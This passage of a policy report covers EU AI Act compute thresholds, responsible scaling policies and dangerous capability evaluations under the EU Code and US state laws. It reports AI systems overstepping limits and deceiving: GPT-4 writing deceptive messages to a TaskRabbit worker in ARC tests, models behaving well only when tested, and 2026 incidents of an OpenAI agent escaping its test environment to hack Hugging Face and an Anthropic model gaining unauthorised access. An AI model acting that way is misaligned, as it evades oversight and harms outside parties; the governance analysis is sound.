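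The one-third threshold could still be right, since the Commission is looking for a significant change in the model and 2% may not be one. But the Commission cites no experiment for its figure, only an "expectation" that modifications of this size will matter. California's vetoed SB 1047 had used a similar ratio, covering anyone who used 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. The only evidence that the bill influenced the Commission is that it came first.

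### The research that the duty created

The Act clearly created demand for technical work. After the political agreement of December 2023, the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, began studying the Act's unclear technical terms. It concluded that it needed more research, and between September 2024 and June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts who produced six studies.

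*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one of the six studies, proposed a complete accounting method. Developers would count computation that directly updates the weights or creates inputs tailored to the model's current state. They could leave out minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. They would estimate the total with both the hardware and the parameter method and report the geometric mean, because the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models.

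The Commission's guidelines acknowledge input from the expert pool, and both the guidelines and the study make computation "directly contributing to parameter updates" the core of the count. The study's influence is therefore fairly well documented, but the Commission adopted only part of its approach. The Commission let providers choose a single method, so a company near the threshold can pick whichever gives the lower figure. It also counted the compute used to generate private synthetic data, without the exception the study would have made for data that other developers could reuse. The Act's preamble mentions synthetic data by name, which left the Commission little choice.

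Developers also wanted common rules for counting compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, argues in its brief *Measuring Training Compute* that compute thresholds need clear measurement standards if safety duties are to be proportionate. The Forum would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, but for now it accepts compute as one of several possible triggers for testing.

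Even with a common method for counting training compute, regulators still have to trust the figures developers report. *FLOP around and find out*, a forum post about international agreements on AI, points out that today's thresholds depend entirely on self-reporting and explores how outsiders could estimate training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could expose false reports, but it would also flag honest developers with better algorithms.

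Regulators also need to know how many models each threshold covers, and much of that information comes from Epoch AI's public database. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that when the guidelines came out, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be above it. Pistillo and Villalobos used Epoch's data from December 2024 and found about 20 models above 10^25 and none known to be above 10^26.

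*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute in the coming months. California's law covers far fewer developers, roughly five to eight companies according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

### Where the count stops tracking capability

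Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, and Epoch has concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor. A threshold used as a first filter can still work without ranking models correctly, as long as it catches them all. But the GPT-5 case shows that a developer can advance the frontier without using more training compute than before.

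One cause is the rise of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. Developers typically train them by having a pre-trained model attempt a problem many times, then adjusting its weights to favour the attempts that worked. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek spent about 20% of its R1 model's compute after pre-training. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning, an earlier post-training stage, added only about 1% to the compute for Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

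Generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training passes would have missed more than 99% of the total. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data should capture the compute used for generation, but a developer who applies the six-operations formula only to the tokens used for training will undercount badly.

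Compute spent when people use the model is a bigger problem, because neither the AI Act nor SB 53 counts it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute per answer can usually substitute for about 100 times as much training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could sometimes match one trained with 10^26. Every answer requires the extra compute, so this is expensive for a popular chatbot but might be cheap for someone who needs help with a single cyberattack.

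Distillation creates a different gap. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by up to a factor of ten. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent model, so a capable distilled model can stay below the threshold. The exclusion is reasonable, because counting the parent's compute would push every small model distilled from a large one over the threshold, including many weak ones.

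Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that if progress stopped coming mainly from scaling up pre-training, many more companies might produce frontier models, and regulators could no longer rely on watching a few familiar companies. He wrote in January 2025, when reports of disappointing large training runs were common but disputed. Epoch still describes pre-training compute as a primary driver of capability, so the threshold still has some use as a filter, though it works less well than it did.

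### Proposed repairs, and what governments have adopted

The EU and California have already adopted the simplest fix, which is to count more than pre-training. Neither counts all the compute a company uses in development. The Commission deliberately excludes exploratory research, even though that research may produce the very methods that reduce the compute needed to train the next model. Pistillo and Villalobos would also adjust the count for compute saved by reusing existing models and for compute used when a model runs. Neither the Commission's guidelines nor SB 53 includes such adjustments. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, which makes the estimates a weak basis for a legal duty.

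Adding capability tests to the trigger would address the problem more directly. The AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks to its criteria for systemic risk, and a company that contests its classification can already submit test results. But the July 2025 guidelines left further benchmarks to a future legal act, and compute remained the trigger in practice.

A third idea is to regulate developers by their revenue or spending, which avoids arguments about which computation belongs to which model. SB 53 does this in part with its $500 million revenue test. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the company must also have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The revenue test therefore narrows the law's reach and cannot cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold. It also exempts a well-funded laboratory with little revenue from the heaviest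 duties. A threshold based on research spending would fix that exemption, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act uses one.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that it would cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and planned to brief member states in September 2025. By April 2026 it had not committed to an update.

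The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule. So enforcement of the general-purpose duties apparently began the following week with the 2023 number still in place.

California considered giving its attorney general similar power. An early California Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a version that would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. According to a second Assembly analysis, legislators later replaced that power with a requirement that the Department of Technology make annual recommendations.

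## Responsible scaling policies, from a METR proposal to state and EU law

A compute threshold determines only which developers a law covers. Their obligations come largely from the responsible scaling policy (RSP), an idea proposed in September 2023 by ARC Evals, a team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR. Within about two years, versions of the idea had entered a California statute and the EU's Code of Practice, though the California statute left out the promise to pause.

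### What an RSP has to state

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a statement of two things: the level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling up its models. A good RSP has five parts:

- **Limits:** the test results or other observations that would make further scaling unsafe.
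- **Protections:** the safeguards the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- **Evaluation:** the procedures for catching early signs that a model is nearing a limit.
- **Response:** what the developer will do if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, including a pause.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the developer is keeping its word, and how it may change the policy.

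In METR's biological example, a future model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail. Before deploying that model, the developer would need safeguards that reliably stop users from getting such help. Without them, it could not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. The developer would also need, before building the model, security strong enough to prevent anyone from stealing the weights. If it lacked that security, it would have to lock down the weights as well as it could and stop developing further models with the same abilities.

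METR presented these conditional commitments as acceptable to people with opposite views of the risk. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can support an RSP because the tests should find them and halt scaling, while people who think the fears are overblown can support it because the tests should find nothing and development should continue. *The current state of RSPs*, a forum post from about a year later, similarly argues that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond to them.

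This is a good argument for conditional commitments, but the two camps still have to agree on which result counts as a warning, and someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely has little reason to accept a sensitive trigger. The argument also depends on tests that work. METR admitted that the science was very new, and that nobody could be sure of finding measures that catch real danger early without constant false alarms.

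METR also considered what would happen if only careful companies stopped scaling. It suggested that an RSP could let a developer continue if the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and the developer had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using this clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

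In October 2023, after feedback from readers, METR revised the page to stress that RSPs were a first step for companies and not a substitute for regulation. It hoped companies would quickly try out tests and safeguards, and that regulators could later adopt what worked and hire the people who had done the work.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) adopted the first RSP on 19 September, a week before METR posted its general description. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals in the policy for "substantial advice and collaboration", and credited it in the announcement with originating the framework. Anthropic also said it hoped the policy would give policymakers "useful inspiration".

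The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks testing whether it could replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

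Each level required security measures for storing the model and safeguards for deploying it. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to build stronger models before it could meet those requirements, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

To avoid training a dangerous model by accident, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It aimed to make the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would actually become dangerous. In the worst case, a model just below the trigger at one test could grow fourfold before the next, leaving it below the danger level by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. This design is sensible, but the safety margin depends on how accurately the danger level is estimated.

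If a test was triggered before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume if it found that the test had been too cautious, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

Two smaller provisions became important later. The board had to approve any change to the policy, and the change had to appear in the published document before it took effect. Anthropic also said it would not treat equally dangerous models from other companies as a reason to relax its standards, since doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

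### From companies to governments

The first attempt to turn the idea into law came before either document. California state senator Scott Wiener's SB 294, which TIME magazine covered on 13 September 2023, would have required developers to practise "responsible scaling". They would have had to tell the state how they planned to test models, how they would respond to signs of danger, and under what conditions they would consider further scaling dangerous. A reviewing body would have assessed the plans and run audits as needed.

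*Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, says that ARC "was consulted in the development of the bill" and quotes Christiano in support of requiring such policies. This link is direct and documented, but SB 294 was an intent bill, which California legislators use to invite comments, and it could not become law at that stage of the session.

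The British government was working on the same idea before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) includes answers from a letter dated 5 October, and the first of its nine headings is "Responsible Capability Scaling". On 27 October, the government announced in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that the companies had complied.

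The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which appeared the same day, kept nearly all of METR's proposal. It listed risk thresholds, safeguards to match each one, preparations to pause, and checks by outsiders. It suggested setting thresholds low enough to leave a buffer, as Anthropic had done. It also added a role for governments, which companies would notify when a model reached a threshold and again before deploying it. But the paper presented these processes as options, and the government said it was not "suggesting or mandating" any combination of them.

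The evidence of METR's influence is a little weaker in Britain than in California. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties and pointed to a speech by Donelan that discussed responsible scaling. The British paper credits companies, academics and research institutes without naming any of them. METR's influence is very likely, but the specific account of it comes from METR and not from the people who drafted the paper.

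Britain and South Korea then turned the menu into a pledge at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, commits companies to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They would also publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

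The Seoul commitments kept the pause but let each company set its own limit. Companies could define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. They had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking them.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies that December. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so by METR's count at least eight were ten months past the deadline. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development. CSIS cites a tracker that graded companies on the Seoul commitments and found only Anthropic doing relatively well, with a B minus.

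### The bills and the European code

Wiener's second attempt, SB 1047, relied on the existence of company policies. His office presented the bill as requiring basic precautions "in line with industry-leading best practices". But its shutdown requirement and its duties for cloud providers and auditors went well beyond those practices. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's co-sponsors were three advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

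Anthropic's reaction shows how much the bill differed from a policy a company writes for itself. Fortune (2024) reported that, after the bill was amended, Anthropic told Governor Newsom its benefits probably outweighed its harms. The company liked the bill's transparency and its push for companies to invest in reducing risk, but still worried about broad enforcement and heavy reporting requirements. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

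The expert working group he then convened centred its June 2025 report on transparency. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, says that SB 53 "enacts recommendations" of the group, including public safety protocols and reporting of the most critical incidents. Wiener's office therefore credits the group with SB 53's disclosure duties, although SB 294 and SB 1047 had already included safety plans.

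The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, specifies what a signatory's framework must contain in more detail than any American law does. For each systemic risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must usually also involve independent external evaluators.

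Kodama and Chen explain that the Code also requires signatories to defend their models at least against non-state outside attackers and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. Anthropic's 2023 policy had likewise made protection from non-state attackers the core of its ASL-3 security. The resemblance is suggestive, but it justifies only the label "sequence only", because a security expert who knew nothing of RSPs might well have drawn the line in the same place.

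SB 53 followed in September 2025. It kept the published framework and its thresholds, let developers decide the content of both, and dropped SB 1047's requirements for shutdown and outside evaluation. New York's RAISE Act ended up similar. CSIS reports that the bill's first version required third-party evaluations and protected whistleblowers, and that the signed text did neither. The signed text requires more detailed frameworks than California does, and incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

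The table shows what became of each element. The first column describes Anthropic's 2023 policy, which put METR's proposal into practice.

| | Anthropic's first RSP (2023) | UK list (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | EU Code (2025) | SB 53 and RAISE (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Defined for the next level | Suggested, as risk thresholds | Company sets them | Focus on "critical harms" | Measurable tiers required | Developer sets its own |
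| Duty to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute | Suggested | Promised, method open | Required | Required, with standards | Developer describes and follows its own method |
| Promise to pause | Explicit | Prepare to pause | "In the extreme" | Full shutdown ability | Proceed only if risk is acceptable | None, unless the framework contains one |
| Outside check | Expert testers; results to internal governing bodies | Suggested | Company explains any role | Third-party auditors | Usually required | Disclose whether used |
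| Publication | Policy, and results where possible | Encouraged | Framework required | Safety protocol, redacted if needed | Summary may be enough | Framework, redacted if needed |
| Penalty | None | None | None | New legal liability | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeats in New York |

California and New York added penalties to responsible scaling policies but left out the requirement to pause. The EU has both penalties and a requirement to pause, although the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, subject to the regulator's scrutiny.

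### How SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding

SB 53 works in three steps. First, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, reduces catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights and works with third parties.

Second, the law leaves the substance of the framework to the developer. For example, the framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and these may have several tiers. The law does not specify which abilities should trigger a threshold, which test to use or what must happen when a model reaches one.

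Third, the attorney general can sue a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to a developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits.

Suppose a company commits in its framework to test, before every major release, whether its model can help with biological weapons. If the company skips the test, it breaks the law, even though no statute mentions that test. If the framework says only that the company "may" run the test, skipping it does not break the law. If the company removes the commitment before the release, the law generally lets it release the model without the test.

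Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that a company must update its framework at least once a year and publish any changed version, with its reasons, within thirty days. This publication rule requires less than Anthropic's first RSP, which promised that changes would be published before they took effect. Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report, so he knows the thinking behind the law but is not a neutral judge of it.

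The penalty is also small for the companies concerned. The framework duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company might commit several violations in one episode, and a lawsuit could embarrass it badly, but the fine alone would give a developer little financial reason to keep a promise that meant a costly delay.

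### Do self-written rules reward vague promises?

Critics distrusted RSPs before any law relied on them. In an online discussion, Akash Wasil complained that they could amount to companies saying "Let us keep scaling, and trust us to figure it out over time". He was not convinced that supporters meant to weaken the policy debate, but he wanted them to do more to earn trust. Penalizing companies for breaking their own rules addresses part of his complaint, but it also makes part of the problem worse by giving them a new reason to write rules so loose that they cannot break them.

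The published policies already differed a great deal in how firmly they committed each company. METR's 2025 comparison quotes Meta's framework as saying that "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. xAI's framework refers to thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". If those sentences appeared in frameworks under SB 53, California could enforce Meta's fairly easily and xAI's hardly at all, so the company that made the firmer commitment would face more legal risk.

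SB 53 has the benefit of making even vague promises public, so researchers, journalists and customers can compare them, but these comparisons have not yet changed much. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, which found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

The better reply is that lawmakers had no good alternative. In 2023 there were no settled tests for dangerous capabilities, and a statute that named specific tests would probably have become outdated. Companies' policies gave legislators a list of subjects a safety plan should cover, along with some evidence that a company could write one and stay in business. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a forum post from the early debate, similarly argued to people who wanted an immediate halt to AI development that calls for a pause lacked a coherent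 policy, while RSPs were a concrete proposal and a necessary first step.

The template was useful. SB 53's list includes thresholds, protections, assessment and accountability, which roughly match four of METR's five parts. CSIS reports that Oxford researchers found a great deal of alignment between several company frameworks and the EU Code. Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework for legislators while they were debating the state bills.

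But a law modelled on what companies already do is unlikely to require much more of them. CSIS found that the bills closest to industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed, and it describes the most widely accepted measures as a lowest common denominator. The fifth part of METR's proposal, which covers what a company does when its protections fall behind, could burden a company most, and it is the one part that SB 53 does not require.

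### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

In December 2025, METR's comparison still listed Anthropic, under version 2.2 of its RSP, among the companies with conditions for halting development. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that version 3.0 dropped the earlier pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's index has since listed version 3.1.

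A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, less careful developers may build the same dangerous models. METR had allowed for this in 2023, but its exception required a company to declare that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had reserved any substantial loosening for an extreme emergency. A condition about competitors' progress is much easier to meet, because in a close race no company has a significant lead.

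If every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause when the leading companies were close together, which is also when competition puts the most pressure on safety. The obvious solution is a rule that applies to every developer, and METR had said that RSPs should lead to such rules. SB 53 does not provide one, because it holds each company only to its own policy.

SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework. Kodama and Chen count Anthropic among the developers the law governs. Now that the framework no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause, California cannot penalise the company for breaking one. Anthropic's legal duty therefore weakened without a vote in the legislature. The law required Anthropic to explain the change, but gave no official the power to reject it.

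Competition is a likelier reason for the change than the legal risk of making promises. The change came after the law, but that doesn't show the law caused it, and a fine of $1 million seems a poor explanation when a pause could cost a leading developer far more. The legal incentive could still affect the next company that is deciding between "will" and "may".

Some duties apply regardless of what a company writes in its framework. In California, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Whistleblower protections apply too. Illinois goes further and requires independent audits.

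The EU Code is more robust because it also sets some of what a company's policy must contain. Anthropic signed the Code, so rewriting its own policy does not release it from the requirement to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Anthropic could still argue that a risk is acceptable because its competitors are taking the same one, but since August 2026 it has had to defend that judgement to a regulator that can fine it.

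### Congress and the state laws

Congress could replace this arrangement with a national one, or remove the state laws and put little in their place. The Senate rejected the second option in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration has kept trying to block state AI laws since then. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader to oppose HB 286. That bill used the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and would have required a public safety plan. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

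In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Preemption means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, objected to a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Keith quotes him as saying. Matt Schruers, the industry representative on the panel, replied that the priority was a single standard companies could follow in all fifty states.

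Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers developers training models above 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from adding their own rules on how developers disclose risks, submit to outside audits and report incidents. These include the main subjects of SB 53 and RAISE. Broadband Breakfast notes that states would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for companies that deploy AI.

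Trahan outlined her revision, which would leave stricter state laws in place, on 19 November, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. This improves the prospects of her version, although President Trump could still veto it.

Under such a bill, someone would have to decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal one. That is fairly easy for a reporting deadline, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but much harder for a law like SB 53. The protection its framework duty provides depends on what each company has written and may change when a company revises its policy.

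## Dangerous capability evaluations in the EU code of practice and US state laws

A promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold is useful only if someone can tell when that happens. Developers and outside testers use dangerous capability evaluations to try to find out. The EU's Code of Practice sets standards for these tests, while California and New York let developers choose their own methods.

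### How an evaluation works

Evaluators start with a specific harm. One concern at ARC Evals, the team that became METR, was that a model might copy itself onto new computers and raise the money to keep running. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called this "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*.

The evaluators then break the harm into smaller tasks they can test. ARC Evals chose 12 computer tasks, from looking up information on Wikipedia to conducting a phishing campaign, according to *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*, a forum post whose author repeated the tests.

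The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. A language model only produces text, so the team connected models such as GPT-4 to software that let the models run commands on a computer and use a browser. Evaluators can also reword the instructions, allow more attempts or fine-tune the model on similar tasks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-3 as an example of what testers can miss without such work. Many months after GPT-3's release, researchers showed that it did significantly better on some problems if it wrote out its reasoning first.

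Finally, the evaluators compare the score with a threshold, and the result depends heavily on the scoring rule. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 95% of the questions in a coding interview, but the model had 100 attempts at each question and needed only one success. A threshold of, say, 50% on that interview would mean little without a specified number of attempts.

### From the GPT-4 tests to the drafters of the Code

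Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions. ARC tested whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources. In one experiment, ARC used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs.

OpenAI reported that ARC had found the model ineffective at autonomous replication, but cautioned that the experiments were preliminary and that ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model. OpenAI said ARC would need to do its own fine-tuning and test the final version before a reliable judgement was possible. In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described itself as "committed to independent auditing" and called its efforts so far initial steps.

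Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues proposed using this kind of testing to govern AI. The paper's 21 authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. They cited ARC's tests as early work in the field and listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, manipulation, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation". They also proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued harmful aims of its own.

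Many of their recommendations have counterparts in the Code.

| Subject | Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | Code of Practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for testing | Rules could set a minimum, including for outsiders | At least 20 business days suggested for most tests |
| Hidden abilities | Bring them out by prompting or fine-tuning | At least match what likely misusers could do |
| Models that deceive testers | Develop tests that can rule this out | Minimise the risk with state-of-the-art techniques |
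| Outside testers | Mandatory external audits | Independent evaluators, with two exemptions |
| After release | Continuous review | Monitoring, and usually a new report every six months for the most capable models |

Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung both helped write the paper. Bengio chaired the Code's group on technical risk mitigation, and a Commission notice republished by IEU Monitoring (2024) lists Anderljung as a vice-chair of the group on internal risk management. A third group, led by Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, handled evaluations. One of its vice-chairs, Alexander Zacherl, had helped build the autonomous systems evaluations team at the UK's AI safety institute. All three groups worked on the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on testing.

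This link therefore gets the grade "shared people". It is not a documented link because the chapter does not cite the 2023 paper, although it does name a RAND report on securing model weights. The drafters also had many other sources for the same ideas. By 2025 several companies' own frameworks included such tests, and the European Commission says around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops.

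However the paper's ideas reached the Code, their caveats were better preserved than those attached to the compute thresholds. The paper warned that testers might miss hidden abilities and that a model might behave well only because someone was testing it. The Code requires signatories to address both problems.

### What the Code requires of an evaluation

The Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces with a statement from the drafters, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

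- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** helping someone carry out an attack or cause an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk they find, they must run evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", a phrase the Code defines as going beyond best practice. The standard therefore rises as research improves, and the drafters did not have to name tests that would soon be out of date. But a company and the regulator can disagree about what the state of the art was at the time.

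The evaluations must have internal validity, meaning that the results are accurate for the test setting, and external validity, meaning that the results are a reasonable guide to what happens outside it. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the evaluations. Elicitation must match how people are likely to use the model. If a company plans to sell a model as an agent with a browser, testing it only as a plain chatbot is not enough.

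Under the Code, evaluators should also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough testing time for most risks and methods, so a shorter test does not automatically break the Code. Evaluators also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough staff and engineering support to check whether a low score came from a software bug or a refusal.

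The company must send the results to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random samples would miss the cheating 59% of the time, but the AI Office can ask for more samples.

Signatories must normally use independent external evaluators as well as their own. One exemption applies if a signatory searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot find anyone qualified. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

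The drafters said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the EU's compute threshold within a few years. If the Commission keeps the current threshold, evaluators may become scarce and companies may use this exemption often.

The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The exemption sensibly spares companies from repeating weeks of tests on a smaller version of an existing model.

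However, the reference can be any model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore skip external evaluation by comparing its new model with one that no outsider had tested.

### What California and New York leave to the developer

SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act let developers choose their test methods. Kodama and Chen compare SB 53 with the Code and list standards for model evaluation only under the Code. A developer could test a model for two days without disabling any of its refusals, describe this accurately in its framework, and comply with California law. The same test would almost certainly fall short of the Code.

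The laws also cover slightly different harms. SB 53 includes AI systems that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own, but not the manipulation of large populations. It also requires developers to report a model that deceptively subverts their controls, except when this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. Without this exception, developers who looked hardest for deception would have the most incidents to report.

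### The first use of the Commission's powers

The AI Office's enforcement powers include requesting technical documents, running its own evaluations and demanding corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office gained these powers in August 2026 and made its first formal requests that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

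Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. The other covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. So one of the regulator's first questions was whether companies had arranged adequate outside testing. A request for information is only a preliminary step, but incorrect or misleading answers can lead to fines. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

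The Commission did not publicly name the companies that received the safety requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office reportedly found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

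*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Code covers a model's development as well as its sale, but it is voluntary, so a signatory's commitment to it cannot settle what the Act covers.

The OpenAI incident also shows that an evaluation can itself cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues warned of this in 2023 and suggested that, in the extreme case, a badly managed test of whether a model could spread by itself might end with the model spreading.

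### One model with three scores

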